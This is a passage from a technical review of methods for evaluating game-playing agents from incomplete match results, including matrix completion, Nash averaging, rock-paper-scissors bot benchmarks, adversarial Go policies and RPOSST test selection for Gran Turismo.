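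By the simple Hoeffding calculation, each of these three pairings needs about 740 games, or about 2,200 in all. The 15 pairings between good and bad agents need only about 120 games altogether. The ten pairings between bad agents are exact ties, so a method could play any number of games on them without finding a better agent. In this example, the information-based method did clearly better than ResponseGraphUCB.

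The new method's advantage grew when Rashid and colleagues gave both algorithms two facts: that the two players' win rates add up to one, and which groups of entries were equal. An evaluator would usually know the first fact but seldom the second. All of their test games were artificial and had at most eight agents. Exact ties favoured the new method because Rowland and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover them, though near-ties are common among successive versions of the same program.

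The method requires a lot of computation. With the settings used in both examples, choosing a match takes 320,000 calculations of α-Rank. To reduce the computation, Rashid and colleagues played each chosen match ten times in the smaller example and 500 times in the larger one before choosing again. They also tried choosing the match expected to shift the distribution over rankings the most, which takes much less computation and worked about as well. The computation is easier to justify when matches are slow. They estimate that a chess game at up to a minute a move takes about 40 minutes, and a match of the video game Dota 2 can take two hours.

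Close matches may also be unimportant to someone who only wants a good agent. Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues (2026), in *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing*, studied how to choose an agent for each game in two collections, one of over 100 video games and one of over 1,000 board games and puzzles. They measured regret, the difference in expected reward between the best agent for a game and the chosen one. An earlier algorithm, GapE, gives extra trials to agents whose results are close to the best. If several agents almost always win a game, GapE runs many trials to separate them, although choosing any of them would add almost no regret. Stephenson and colleagues instead run the trials that could reduce regret the most across all the games, and their method made substantially better choices than earlier algorithms.

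An evaluator can estimate an agent's population score without determining who is stronger in a nearly even pairing. If the agent has 100 equally weighted opponents, an error of 5 percentage points in one pairing changes its score by only 0.05 percentage points. The games that α-Rank requires for that pairing would be more useful against other opponents.

### Filling in pairings that nobody played

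ResponseGraphUCB has to play every profile at least once, and with a thousand agents there are about half a million pairings. Another approach is to play some of the pairings and predict the rest from patterns in the payoff matrix.

This works best when the matrix has a low rank. A matrix of rank r can be written as a sum of r products:

A_ij = Σ_(k=1 to r) x_ik y_jk

In a payoff matrix of rank r, r numbers describe each agent as a row player and another r describe it as a column player. For 100 agents and a rank of 2, that is at most 400 numbers instead of 10,000 payoffs. A matrix completion algorithm looks for values of these numbers that reproduce the observed payoffs, then uses them to fill in the others. Film recommendation services use matrix completion to predict ratings for films a customer has not seen.

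Du, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion*, show that the number of randomly chosen payoff matrix entries needed to rank n agents well grows in proportion to nr log n, where r is the rank of the matrix. If r is fixed, this grows much more slowly than n², the number of entries in the full matrix.

A matrix of win rates often doesn't have low rank, but a transformation of it may. Under the Elo model, the odds that i beats j, p_ij/(1 − p_ij), equal a number for i divided by a number for j, so the matrix of odds has rank one. If A beats B in 75% of games and B beats C in 75%, the odds are 3 to 1 each time, so the predicted odds that A beats C are 9 to 1, or a win rate of 90%. *Ranking Recovery from Limited Comparisons using Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Levy, Vahid and Giryes, 2018) also converts pairwise results into a matrix that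 would have rank one without noise.

Under Elo, the logit (the logarithm of the odds) of each win rate is proportional to the difference between two ratings, so the table of logits has a rank of at most 2. Adding a term of the form x_i y_j − x_j y_i raises the rank by at most 2 and lets the table represent cycles, which Elo cannot. Balduzzi and colleagues have argued that low-rank logits are a reasonable approximation in many applications. The logit is infinite when an agent has won or lost every game against an opponent, which happens often when each pairing has only a few games, so the evaluator has to adjust the observed win rates slightly towards 50%.

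Rowland and colleagues compared matrix completion on win rates, odds and logits for the ten soccer agents. They varied the share of observed entries and the assumed rank of the matrix. Completing the logits generally gave the smallest ranking errors. They regard this result as preliminary, and suggest matrix completion for cases where an evaluator cannot play every profile even once.

Du and colleagues examined the ranks of larger payoff matrices from earlier research:

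| Game | Policies | Rank of payoff matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Disc game (an artificial game with cycles) | 1,000 | 2 |
| Elo game | 1,000 | 38 |
| Blotto (dividing troops among battlefields) | 1,001 | 50 |
| Kuhn poker | 64 | 64 |
| Noughts and crosses | 880 | 880 |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | 888 | 888 |

The Elo game has a rank of 38 rather than 2, probably because its payoffs are not logits. The last three matrices have the highest rank possible, so no low-rank matrix reproduces them exactly, but one can still come close if most of the variation it misses is small. Du and colleagues approximated the AlphaStar matrix with a rank of 32. On selected games, they reduced the number of entries by 60% to 80%. With a rank of 32 and 888 agents, nr log n is about 24% of all entries, which is consistent with this reduction, although the theory doesn't specify the constant of proportionality.

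These savings come from tests in which every observed payoff was exact. Du and colleagues also give a guarantee for noisy payoffs, but the number of games it requires per pairing contains a factor that is already about 10²² for ten agents. The guarantee therefore shows that the method works given enough games, but it doesn't help in choosing how many to play.

Completion can fail when the matrix is not close to low rank. Xu and Yuan (2021), in *On Recovering the Best Rank-r Approximation from Few Entries*, show that a small sample of entries can be enough to reliably recover a matrix's best low-rank approximation, even when that approximation is poor. The evaluator may then get stable estimates that are wrong for many pairings. These errors can partly cancel out in a population score, but α-Rank depends on which agent wins each pairing, so a small error in a close pairing can reverse the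 predicted winner.

Another problem is that an important result may be confined to a few entries. Suppose 100 agents are evenly matched, except that one of them always beats one of the others. The matrix of their results has low rank, but an evaluator who plays a random 20% of the pairings will miss the exceptional one 80% of the time. Matrix completion will then predict an even match. *Matrix Completion from a Few Entries*, by Keshavan, Oh and Montanari, excludes such cases from its guarantee by requiring the matrix to be "sufficiently unstructured".

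Choosing matches deliberately rather than at random can reduce the number required. *Active Algorithms For Preference Learning Problems with Multiple Populations* (2016) describes an algorithm that plays one agent against all the others and uses the results to decide which other columns of the matrix to fill in. Without noise in the results, the number of matches it needs grows with nr. If matches are chosen at random, the number also grows with log² n and with a measure of how concentrated the information is in a few rows or columns.

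Every agent needs to play some matches, because other agents' results contain no information about how a new agent plays. Researchers who want to evaluate future agents therefore choose a fixed set of opponents in advance, as they did in Gran Turismo.

### Choosing tasks as well as agents

Lanctot and colleagues studied a wider problem in which the evaluator also chooses the task. In each round, an algorithm selects a task and two agents, observes each agent's score and updates its ranking. The two agents may not play each other. In the Atari data, for example, a "match" compares two agents' scores in the same single-player game. The tasks play the role that opponents have in a population score.

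The synthetic data had eight agents and 50 tasks. Each task's ranking of the agents was a random variation on the overall ranking that the algorithms had to find. The Atari data simulated the scores of eight players on 57 games, using published means and standard deviations. The table shows each method's average error over 10,000 rounds, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Five sevenths of the error measures failure to identify the top three agents, and the rest measures mistakes in their order.

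| Method | Synthetic, tasks mostly agree | Synthetic, tasks disagree more | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Average score, with more samples for promising agents | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Proportional representation | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 |

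Elo did fairly well in all three tests, though it was never the best of these methods. Averaging scores was best or nearly best on synthetic data but worst on Atari. Soft Condorcet Optimization, which searches for ratings that contradict as few of the observed comparisons as possible, did best on Atari.

Elo's success is less surprising because Lanctot and colleagues chose agents and tasks uniformly at random, so every pair of agents met about equally often. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that Elo then gets each agent's average win rate right, even if there are cycles. Elo also ignores the size of each win, so a task with extreme scores has no more influence than any other. If an evaluator plays some pairings much more than others, as ResponseGraphUCB does, Elo may no longer get the average win rates right.

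The Atari comparison also favours methods based on wins. There was no known true ranking, so Lanctot and colleagues used the one that disagreed least with the agents' orders across the 57 games. Average scores depend on margins, so they may give a different ranking however many samples the evaluator collects. When ranking all eight agents, averaging put about 7 of the 28 pairs in the wrong order over the course of the test, while Elo got fewer than one wrong. Some of this difference probably reflects the choice of target rather than how efficiently each method used its samples.

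Nash averaging did poorly because it treats evaluation as a contest between agents and an opponent who selects tasks. That opponent prefers tasks on which agents score badly, and agents may rank very differently on these tasks than on most others. On 15 of the 57 Atari games, at least 8 of the 28 pairs of agents were ordered differently than in the overall ranking.

Most of the methods picked agents and tasks at random, not according to earlier results, and differed only in how they turned the scores into a ranking. Proportional representation, an exception, looks for a smaller set of tasks that represents the variety of rankings. It did best when rankings varied more across the synthetic tasks, but its best setting kept all 50 tasks, so the improvement may have come from how it combined their results. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how to rank agents from a random sample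 than about which matches to play.

### Choosing opponents to improve a program

Yang and colleagues had language-model agents write game-playing programs and showed how the choice of opponents affects learning. They measured how much the programs improved but did not compare scores from small tests with scores against the full archive, so they give no estimate of the error from using a subset. The agents also used the archive evaluations to revise their programs, and Yang and colleagues say the results do not measure performance against unseen opponents.

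The 12 games had 1,920 archived programs in all. The strongest combination, the model Opus 5.5 with the coding tool Claude Code, reached first place in six games. For the experiments on choosing opponents, Yang and colleagues used another model, GLM-5.3, and three of the games. They compared four rules:

- The agent chose its own opponents.
- The agent started with the program ranked 30th and moved up through stronger ones.
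- It faced opponents drawn at random from the archive.
- It faced only the top four programs.

Moving up the ranking worked best in Pacman and AntWar, and letting the agent choose its opponents worked best in Miracle. Playing only the top four was worst in all three games. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated mismatches provide less useful feedback. If a program loses every test, it is hard to tell which revisions helped, whereas results against opponents of similar strength are more likely to change when the program improves.

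The differences between the better rules are hard to interpret because results varied between runs. A separate experiment varied the number of opponents per request. Its condition with four opponents at a time had the same settings as the agent's own choice in the first experiment. The table gives Elo ratings and, in brackets, places in the archive's ranking.

| Game | Moving up the ranking | Own choice | Own choice, second experiment |
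|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 2,128 (3rd) | 2,097 (4th) | 2,704 (1st) |
| AntWar | 1,312 (6th) | 1,181 (8th) | 1,209 (8th) |
| Miracle | 1,449 (24th) | 1,482 (20th) | 1,519 (16th) |

In Pacman, the results for the agent's own choice differ by 607 points between the two experiments, while the advantage of moving up the ranking in the first experiment was 31 points. AntWar is the only game where the difference between the rules is clearly larger than the difference between the experiments.

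In the second experiment, agents could test a program against one, two, four or eight opponents per request, with 128 tests in total in each case. Four worked best in Pacman and Miracle, and two in AntWar. Testing against eight at a time gives a broader view of each version of the program but allows only 16 requests, so the agent has fewer chances to revise the program and test it again. It can make 32 requests with four opponents and 64 with two.

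Yang and colleagues also tripled the limits of 128 tests and 16 archive evaluations in four games where GLM-5.3 had not come first. GLM-5.3 rose from 26th to 19th in Miracle and from 9th to 6th in AntWar2, but its best results in the other two games did not change.

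## Rock-paper-scissors bots and Go: average score and worst-case loss

An agent with a high average score may still lose heavily to one opponent, and an evaluator who tests only a few opponents can easily miss that one. A set of 43 rock-paper-scissors programs is useful for studying this because researchers have published the results of every pairing. In Go, the most damaging opponent did not exist until researchers trained it.

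### Forty-three bots

A player who picks rock, paper or scissors at random breaks even on average against any opponent. To do better, a player has to find patterns in the opponent's moves and act on them, which creates new patterns for the opponent to find. Around 2000, Darse Billings ran two competitions for bots that tried to do this over 1,000 rounds. In 2023, Marc Lanctot, John Schultz and colleagues made 43 of these bots into a benchmark, described in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*. Competitors wrote 25 of them. The other 18 are mostly simple bots that served as extra opponents, such as one that always plays rock and one that takes its moves from the digits of pi.

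The benchmark has two measures. The first is the average return against a bot drawn at random, which is a population score with equal weights. It can range from −1,000 to 1,000. The second is exploitability, the amount by which a best response would beat the agent. Since nobody can search all possible policies for the best response, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues usually approximate it by the agent's largest average loss to any of the 43 bots:

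E_i = max_j (−A_ij)

The two measures can give very different impressions of the same bot:

| Bot | Average return | Largest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |
| IocaineBot | 255 | 5 |
| PhasenBott | 232 | 112 |
| HalBot | 212 | 176 |
| RussRocker4 | 172 | 530 |
| Shofar | 152 | 17 |
| RandBot (plays at random) | 0 | 1 |
| RockBot (always plays rock) | −610 | 1,000 |

RussRocker4 has the eighth-highest average return of the 43 bots, but one bot beats it by 530 points per game. RandBot is the hardest to exploit but ranks only 27th by average return. To combine the two measures, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues subtract each bot's largest loss from its average return, which moves RussRocker4 down to 29th and RandBot up to 17th. This is equivalent to giving equal weight to a bot's average return against the whole population and its return against the opponent that beats it by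 the most.

Learning agents differed in similar ways. An algorithm designed to approach an equilibrium lost by no more than about 20 to 40 points to any bot, but its average was slightly below zero because it did not exploit any of them. Another method learned during each game which moves worked best after each possible previous round. It averaged 178 and lost by up to 91. When it instead chose among simple rules, such as playing the move that beats the opponent's last one, its average fell to 165 and its largest loss to 16. The best learning agent trained against the 43 bots and a copy of itself. It averaged 258 and lost by at most 11, but both figures come from games against the bots it had trained against.

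A small worst-case loss can be pure noise. A player that moved at random had a largest loss of 9.3 in one set of tests, although its true exploitability is zero. These tests averaged the last 50 evaluations against each bot. If each evaluation was a single game, luck alone would make the largest of 43 average losses about 8 points. One Q-learning agent, with an average score of −0.5 and a largest loss of 8.6, was therefore hard to distinguish from random play. The paper gives this agent's combined score as 8.1, but the two figures imply −9.1.

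### What a subset of the bots misses

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues also tested four sizes of the language model Chinchilla. They gave it the history of the game, asked it to predict the opponent's next move and played the move that would beat the prediction. The table compares its average against all 43 bots with its result against one of them, ZQ_Move.

| Parameters | Average against all 43 bots | Result against ZQ_Move | Largest average loss |
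|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 110 | 80 | 323 |
| 1 billion | 177 | 155 | 175 |
| 7 billion | 199 | 196 | 165 |
| 70 billion | 201 | 196 | 46 |

ZQ_Move alone would have given a good estimate of the average for the two largest models, but an evaluator could know this only from the complete table. Even a perfect estimate of the average would not have shown the main difference between these two models: the smaller one loses to PhasenBott by 165 points, and the larger one by only 46.

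The average depends mostly on weak bots. Seven bots lost to the 7-billion-parameter model by more than 750 points each and account for three quarters of its total score. The model averaged 58 points against the other 36 bots. An evaluator who knew this could use one weak bot to represent all seven and estimate the average well with few opponents, but this would not help find the bots that beat the model.

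If one bot out of n exploits an agent, the chance that the first random draw misses it is (n − 1)/n, the chance that the second also misses it is (n − 2)/(n − 1), and so on. Multiplying these for m draws without repeats, most terms cancel and leave

P(miss) = (n − m)/n

The next table gives this probability for 43 bots, along with the standard error of the 7-billion-parameter model's estimated average. The standard error uses the formula for sampling without repeats and excludes luck within games.

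| Bots drawn | Standard error of the average | Chance of missing one particular bot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 147 | 88% |
| 10 | 97 | 77% |
| 20 | 57 | 53% |
| 30 | 35 | 30% |
| 40 | 15 | 7% |

With a sample of 20 bots, the standard error of the average score is about 3% of the range of possible scores, but the evaluator is still more likely than not to miss the bot that inflicts the worst-case loss. To have a 95% chance of including that bot, the evaluator must draw 41 of the 43. A weakness that several bots can exploit is easier to find. Four bots beat the 7-billion-parameter model by more than 100 points, and a sample of ten misses all four only 33% of the time.

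The bots can lose by more than even the complete table shows. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues trained eight learning agents against each bot and recorded the best result. The bots' largest losses to these agents averaged 420 points, compared with 316 when the opponents came from the population. The trained agents may not have found the best response, so the bots' worst-case losses could be higher still.

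Average scores can also mislead when an agent trained against its test opponents. Agents using the learning algorithm IMPALA averaged about 220 when they trained and played against all 43 bots. When they trained against 33 and played the other ten, they averaged 120 to 130. This is the mean over 50 different choices of the ten held-out bots, so it does not depend on one unusually hard group.

### Weighting the opponents

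With equal weights, each of the 43 bots counts for 2.3% of the score. Leaving out RussRocker4's worst opponent would raise its average from 172 to 189, an error of less than 1% of the range. If that opponent made up 10% of its games and the other bots remained equally weighted, the average would be 117. At 26%, it would be about zero. The loss to this opponent therefore matters a great deal if other players can notice the weakness and switch to the policy that exploits it.

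Nash averaging, the method of Balduzzi and colleagues, derives the weights from the payoff matrix instead of from how often each policy appears. It imagines two players who each choose a set of weights over the agents, p and q. The first player receives

Σ_i Σ_j p_i A_ij q_j

and the second loses the same amount. Balduzzi and colleagues use the log-odds of winning for A_ij, but the method also works with points. At an equilibrium p*, no agent has a positive average result against the weighted mixture, and agent i's score is

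n_i = Σ_j p*_j A_ij

Every agent with a positive weight scores zero, and no agent scores higher. This score is the negative of the regret at equilibrium from the trading studies.

A payoff matrix can have many equilibria, and the choice among them may matter. For example, no bot can expect to win or lose against RandBot, so putting all the weight on RandBot is an equilibrium, apart from noise in the results. Under those weights, Greenberg and RockBot both score zero. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium that spreads the weight most evenly, meaning the one with the highest entropy, and prove that it is always unique.

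This choice also determines how weight is split between identical players. If a second rock player joins one player each of rock, paper and scissors, the equal-weight average of "always paper" rises from 0 to 0.25. At equilibrium, the two rock players have a combined weight of one third, which can be split between them in any proportion. The entropy is 1.58 bits if one has all of it and 1.92 bits if they have equal shares, so the method gives each a weight of one sixth, and "always paper" still scores 0.

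Copies of an agent also distort Elo ratings. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023), A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52% and A beats C in 90%. With ten copies of B, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

Balduzzi and colleagues present resistance to copies as a general property of Nash averaging, but it can fail when the original table has several equilibria. Suppose A and B tie with each other, while C loses to A by 1 point and to B by 2. Any division of the weight between A and B is an equilibrium. The highest-entropy choice gives them half each, so C scores −1.5. If someone adds a copy of A, the highest-entropy choice gives A, its copy and B one third each, and C's score rises to −1.33.

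The problem is worse outside two-player zero-sum games. *Deviation Ratings* notes that extensions of Nash averaging to general games with many players do not guarantee resistance to copies. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The method selects the highest-entropy equilibrium, in which each driver swerves with probability 11/12 and both actions have equal value. Duplicating "go straight" raises this equilibrium's entropy to 0.99 bits, but the equilibria in which only one driver swerves now have 1 bit. The method therefore switches to one of those and, for one of the drivers, rates going straight one point above swerving.

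### When equilibrium weights mislead

Equilibrium weights ignore how common each policy is, so opponents that an agent will rarely meet can largely determine its score, as in the population of 100 rock-paper-scissors players. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that users no longer control the weights and may have good reasons to disagree with them.

A small change in the results can also change the weights abruptly. In one of their examples, three agents form a cycle that becomes less even as a parameter ε increases. When ε is 0.49, A wins 49.5% of its games against C. The equilibrium gives A and C nearly half the weight each, and all three agents score zero. When ε is 0.51, A wins 50.5% of its games against C, so it beats both other agents and gets all the weight. B's score falls to −1.51. Like α-Rank, Nash averaging can therefore depend on which agent is ahead in a nearly even pairing.

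Nash averaging often gives all the weight to a few opponents. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of three simulated drones to play volleyball. To compare versions of their policy, they randomly selected ten policies from all their training runs, including those of competing methods, and played them against each other. Nash averaging assigned weights of 0.56, 0.37 and 0.07 to three policies and zero to the other seven.

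The policy from the final stage of training won 47.6% of games against this mixture, while the one from the previous stage won 31.4%. The final policy also won 71.5% of their direct matches, which agrees with this ranking. But two opponents determine 93% of each score, so a different sample of ten could have produced quite different scores.

Adding a policy to the table can also change the weights. As with the trading agents, an evaluator can check for this by playing the new policy against the mixture. The old weights remain an equilibrium unless the new policy wins more than half its games. The final volleyball policy won 47.6%, which suggests that adding it would leave the weights valid. This check requires games against only three opponents.

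Lanctot, Larson and colleagues also object that Nash averaging can be very sensitive to which agents are in the table, discards most of the available tests and needs scores on comparable scales. They propose ranking the agents on each test and combining the rankings with a voting rule, which lets the evaluator decide how many votes each test gets. But rankings ignore margins, so the largest language model would rank above the next largest on results against PhasenBott whether it led by one point or 120.

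### Opponents that nobody has trained yet

A complete payoff matrix contains only opponents that already exist. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven agents at competitive Pokémon battles. When every agent used the same team, the highest-rated one won 76% of its games against the other ten. Its lowest win rate against a single opponent was 17%, and the two agents were part of a cycle.

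They then trained a new opponent to beat the highest-rated agent. The opponent began as a copy of an agent that had won only 4 of 100 games against the highest-rated one, and after three million training steps it won nearly every game. The strongest agents trained with three, ten and thirty different teams were just as vulnerable.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes an adversary trained against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move, and with about 4,000 it is already much stronger than the best human players.

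| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 84%, so the adversary probably wins more than half its games even against a search that takes over an hour per move on powerful consumer hardware.

The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but human amateurs beat the adversary, so the results form a cycle. Some researchers had argued that cycles become less common among highly skilled players in games like Go, which would make strong programs' results against each other a good guide to their results against weaker ones. An evaluator who included only strong opponents would have left out the adversary.

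People had used KataGo for years as a practice partner and to analyse games, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. The formula for missing one of n opponents does not apply to such an adversary, because even an evaluator who tested KataGo against every existing program would have missed it. Once the adversary exists, it can still have little effect on an equal-weight average. If KataGo won 95% of its games against each of 99 other programs and 3% against the adversary, its average win rate would be about 94%.

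Two other superhuman programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert at Go, also studied the adversary's games and learned to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

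### Defences against a known adversary

Protecting a program against a known adversary was much easier than protecting it against new ones. Wang and colleagues first trained an adversary that won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. After they added a simple rule to KataGo, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. They then repeated the attack against the protected version, which produced the adversary in the table above. It won all 1,048 games against that version, also without search.

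KataGo's developers then added a small number of relevant positions to its training. The adversary lost all 50 games against a resulting version that searched only 32 positions per move. After further training against the improved program, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against both old and newly trained adversaries:

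| Defence | Win rate of earlier adversaries | Win rate of a new adversary | Positions the program searched against the new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on selected positions | 0% | 91% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 81% | 512 |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

An evaluator who used only the earlier adversaries would have thought that all three defences worked. The new adversaries in the first two rows took about 5% or 6% as much computation to train as the programs they beat. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman when it searches as few as 64 positions, so the adversaries were not beating an unusually weak setting.

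The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions. But the last adversary trained during those rounds won 42% even when the program searched 65,536. A result against one adversary at one setting therefore gives only a lower limit on how vulnerable a program is. A failed attack may mean that the program is safe or that the attacker did not train for long enough.

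Training new adversaries also takes a lot of computation. Over the nine rounds, the attacks used 18 times as much as the defences. Tseng and colleagues think a program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough variety of attacks, and suggest looking for ways to produce them with less computation.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried another neural network design. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, it reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. Those games came from the existing adversary, so the improvement does not show how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

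## Two opponents in place of forty-six in Gran Turismo

Sony AI trains agents to drive in the PlayStation racing game Gran Turismo 7. When it prepared to release its agent GT Sophy to players for a limited time in February 2023, it had to pick one of hundreds of good policies. It could not race them all in every situation players might create, and training keeps producing new policies.

*Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) proposes choosing a small, fixed set of opponents in advance and using it to score every later policy. In Gran Turismo, its method, robust population optimization for a small set of test cases (RPOSST), usually picked the same two opponents out of 46. Like Axelrod's regression on five representatives, RPOSST needs complete results for some existing policies. But it tries to limit the largest errors instead of fitting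 well on average, and Morrill and colleagues checked it on held-out policies.

### What the method starts from

The developer gathers some tuning policies and plays each one against every opponent in the pool, which produces a payoff matrix. An "opponent" can also be a situation, such as a particular corner or a wet track. A test consists of a few opponents with weights q_j that add up to one. Its error for policy i is |v̂_i − v_i|, the gap between the policy's test score and its score against the whole pool.

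The developer does not know which policies the test will have to score. If one training run produces aggressive drivers and another produces polite ones, the tuning policies should include both. The target weights may also change, for instance if the game's designers become more tolerant of cars leaving the track, so the developer lists several possible sets of them. Each combination of a tuning policy and a set of weights is a case on which the test can be right or wrong, and the developer assigns each case a probability.

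### Playing against the worst cases

A test with a low average error may still badly misjudge a few policies, and future policies may resemble those few. To guard against this, RPOSST sets up an imaginary game between a test-builder and an antagonist. Each round has four steps:

1. The builder proposes a set of opponents and weights.
2. The method draws N cases at random.
3. The antagonist keeps the k cases with the largest errors.
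4. The builder loses the average error over those k cases and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

*Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* (Chen and Bowling, 2012) introduced this k-of-N scheme for decisions under uncertainty, where the choice with the best average outcome may carry a risk of an intolerable one. k and N control how pessimistic the builder is. The builder minimises the average error if k equals N, and prepares for something close to the worst case if k is 1 and N is large. The main Gran Turismo experiment had 37 tuning policies and four sets of target weights, or 148 cases. With k = 1 and N = 100, the worst of the 148 would come up in about half the rounds.

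In one version of the game, the antagonist chooses without seeing which opponents the builder picked. The builder then benefits from picking at random, and each new policy faces a new set. But scores against different sets are hard to compare, so Morrill and colleagues focus on a version in which the antagonist sees the opponents and the set stays fixed.

### An example with five opponents

A conference poster by Morrill and colleagues illustrates the idea with five policies, numbered from weakest to strongest, that also serve as the opponents. Each policy beats all weaker ones (+1), loses to all stronger ones (−1) and draws with itself (0). The table shows each policy's score on several possible tests.

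| Opponents in the test | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five, equal weights | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 only | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 3 only | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 and 4, equal weights | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1, 3 and 5, weighted 0.27, 0.47 and 0.27 | −0.73 | −0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.07 |

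The strongest opponent makes a poor test because it only separates the best policy from the rest. Policy 4 does well against the pool but scores −1 against this opponent, the same as the weakest policy. The middle opponent divides the policies into three groups, and opponents 2 and 4 together put all five in the right order. With opponents 1, 3 and 5, equal weights would give a largest error of 0.13, about twice the error with the best weights.

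### Finding the weights and the set

For each possible set of opponents, RPOSST finds good weights by regret matching, which shifts weight towards choices that would have done better in earlier rounds. If the test overrates the antagonist's chosen policy, more weight on opponents that beat this policy would have reduced the error. If the test underrates it, more weight on opponents that it beat would have helped. An opponent's regret for the round measures how much better it would have done, in this sense, than the current mixture. The method adds up each opponent's regrets over the rounds, resets negative totals to zero, and makes the new weights proportional to the totals:

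Q_j ← max(0, Q_j + regret_j)

q_j = Q_j / Σ_h Q_h

Suppose the builder starts with equal weights on opponents 1, 3 and 5, and the antagonist picks policy 1. Its test score is −0.67, higher than its true score of −0.8. Policy 1 drew with opponent 1 and lost to the other two, so the regrets are −2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and the next weights are 0, ½ and ½. These weights overcorrect and leave policy 2's score off by 0.6, so the next round moves weight back to opponent 1. The swings get smaller as the regret totals grow.

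RPOSST does this for every possible set and keeps the best one. Forty-six opponents form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 sets of three, which a computer can easily handle, but 1.4 million sets of five. For larger tests, the developer can add opponents in stages, though this may reduce accuracy. Random draws make each set's loss uncertain, so the general version samples the losses repeatedly and eliminates the worst sets one at a time.

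Morrill and colleagues used a version without random draws in their experiments. It minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at the 1% level is the average error over the worst 1% of cases by probability. In Gran Turismo, each of the 148 cases had a probability of 0.68%, so the worst 1% contained all of the worst case and about half of the next. The poker experiments had fewer policies, and every case had a probability above 2%, so the method minimised the largest error. Because this version computes every loss exactly, it can keep the best weights from any round. One run took about 90 seconds for Gran Turismo.

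### What the guarantee covers

If results lie between 0 and 1, then after T rounds the loss of the chosen test is at most 2√(m/T) above the lowest loss possible for a test with m opponents. For two opponents and the 500 rounds in the experiments, this bound is 0.13, or 13 percentage points of win rate. Reducing it to one percentage point would take 80,000 rounds, or about four hours at the same speed. The weights were probably much closer to the best ones than the bound implies. With so few cases, a developer could also find the exact optimum by linear programming.

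The guarantee compares the chosen test only with other tests of the same size. If no two opponents represent the pool well, a test can satisfy the guarantee and still have large errors. The developer can at least check the test's errors on the tuning policies before relying on it.

The errors on new policies are bounded if the tuning policies cover them, which has a precise meaning here. Suppose a new policy's results are a mixture of the tuning policies' results, as if it picked tuning policy i with probability c_i before each race. For any given target weights, its error is then

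|Σ_i c_i (v̂_i − v_i)| ≤ Σ_i c_i |v̂_i − v_i| ≤ max_i |v̂_i − v_i|

so it cannot exceed the largest error on the tuning policies. But a new policy may have strengths and weaknesses that no such mixture reproduces. In the five-opponent example, a new policy that beats opponents 1, 3 and 5 but loses to 2 and 4 has a true score of 0.2. The two-opponent test gives it −1 and the three-opponent test gives it +1, although neither test was off by more than 0.2 for any tuning policy.

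### Results on held-out policies

Real policies are unlikely to be exact mixtures, so the method's usefulness depends on how it does in practice. Morrill and colleagues tested it on three games:

- In Racing Arrows, a simple game they invented, a slower "leader" tries to block a faster "follower". Both choose an angle at the same time. The leader wins if the angles are within 18 degrees of each other, and otherwise whoever travels further wins. A small change of angle can therefore turn a win into a loss.
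- The poker data came from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, with 12 programs from the 2012 limit event and 15 from the 2017 no-limit event.
- The Gran Turismo data came from one-on-one races among 46 policies on a single track, with 20 races per pairing. Three of the policies were the game's built-in drivers. The other 43 were snapshots from different stages of one training run.

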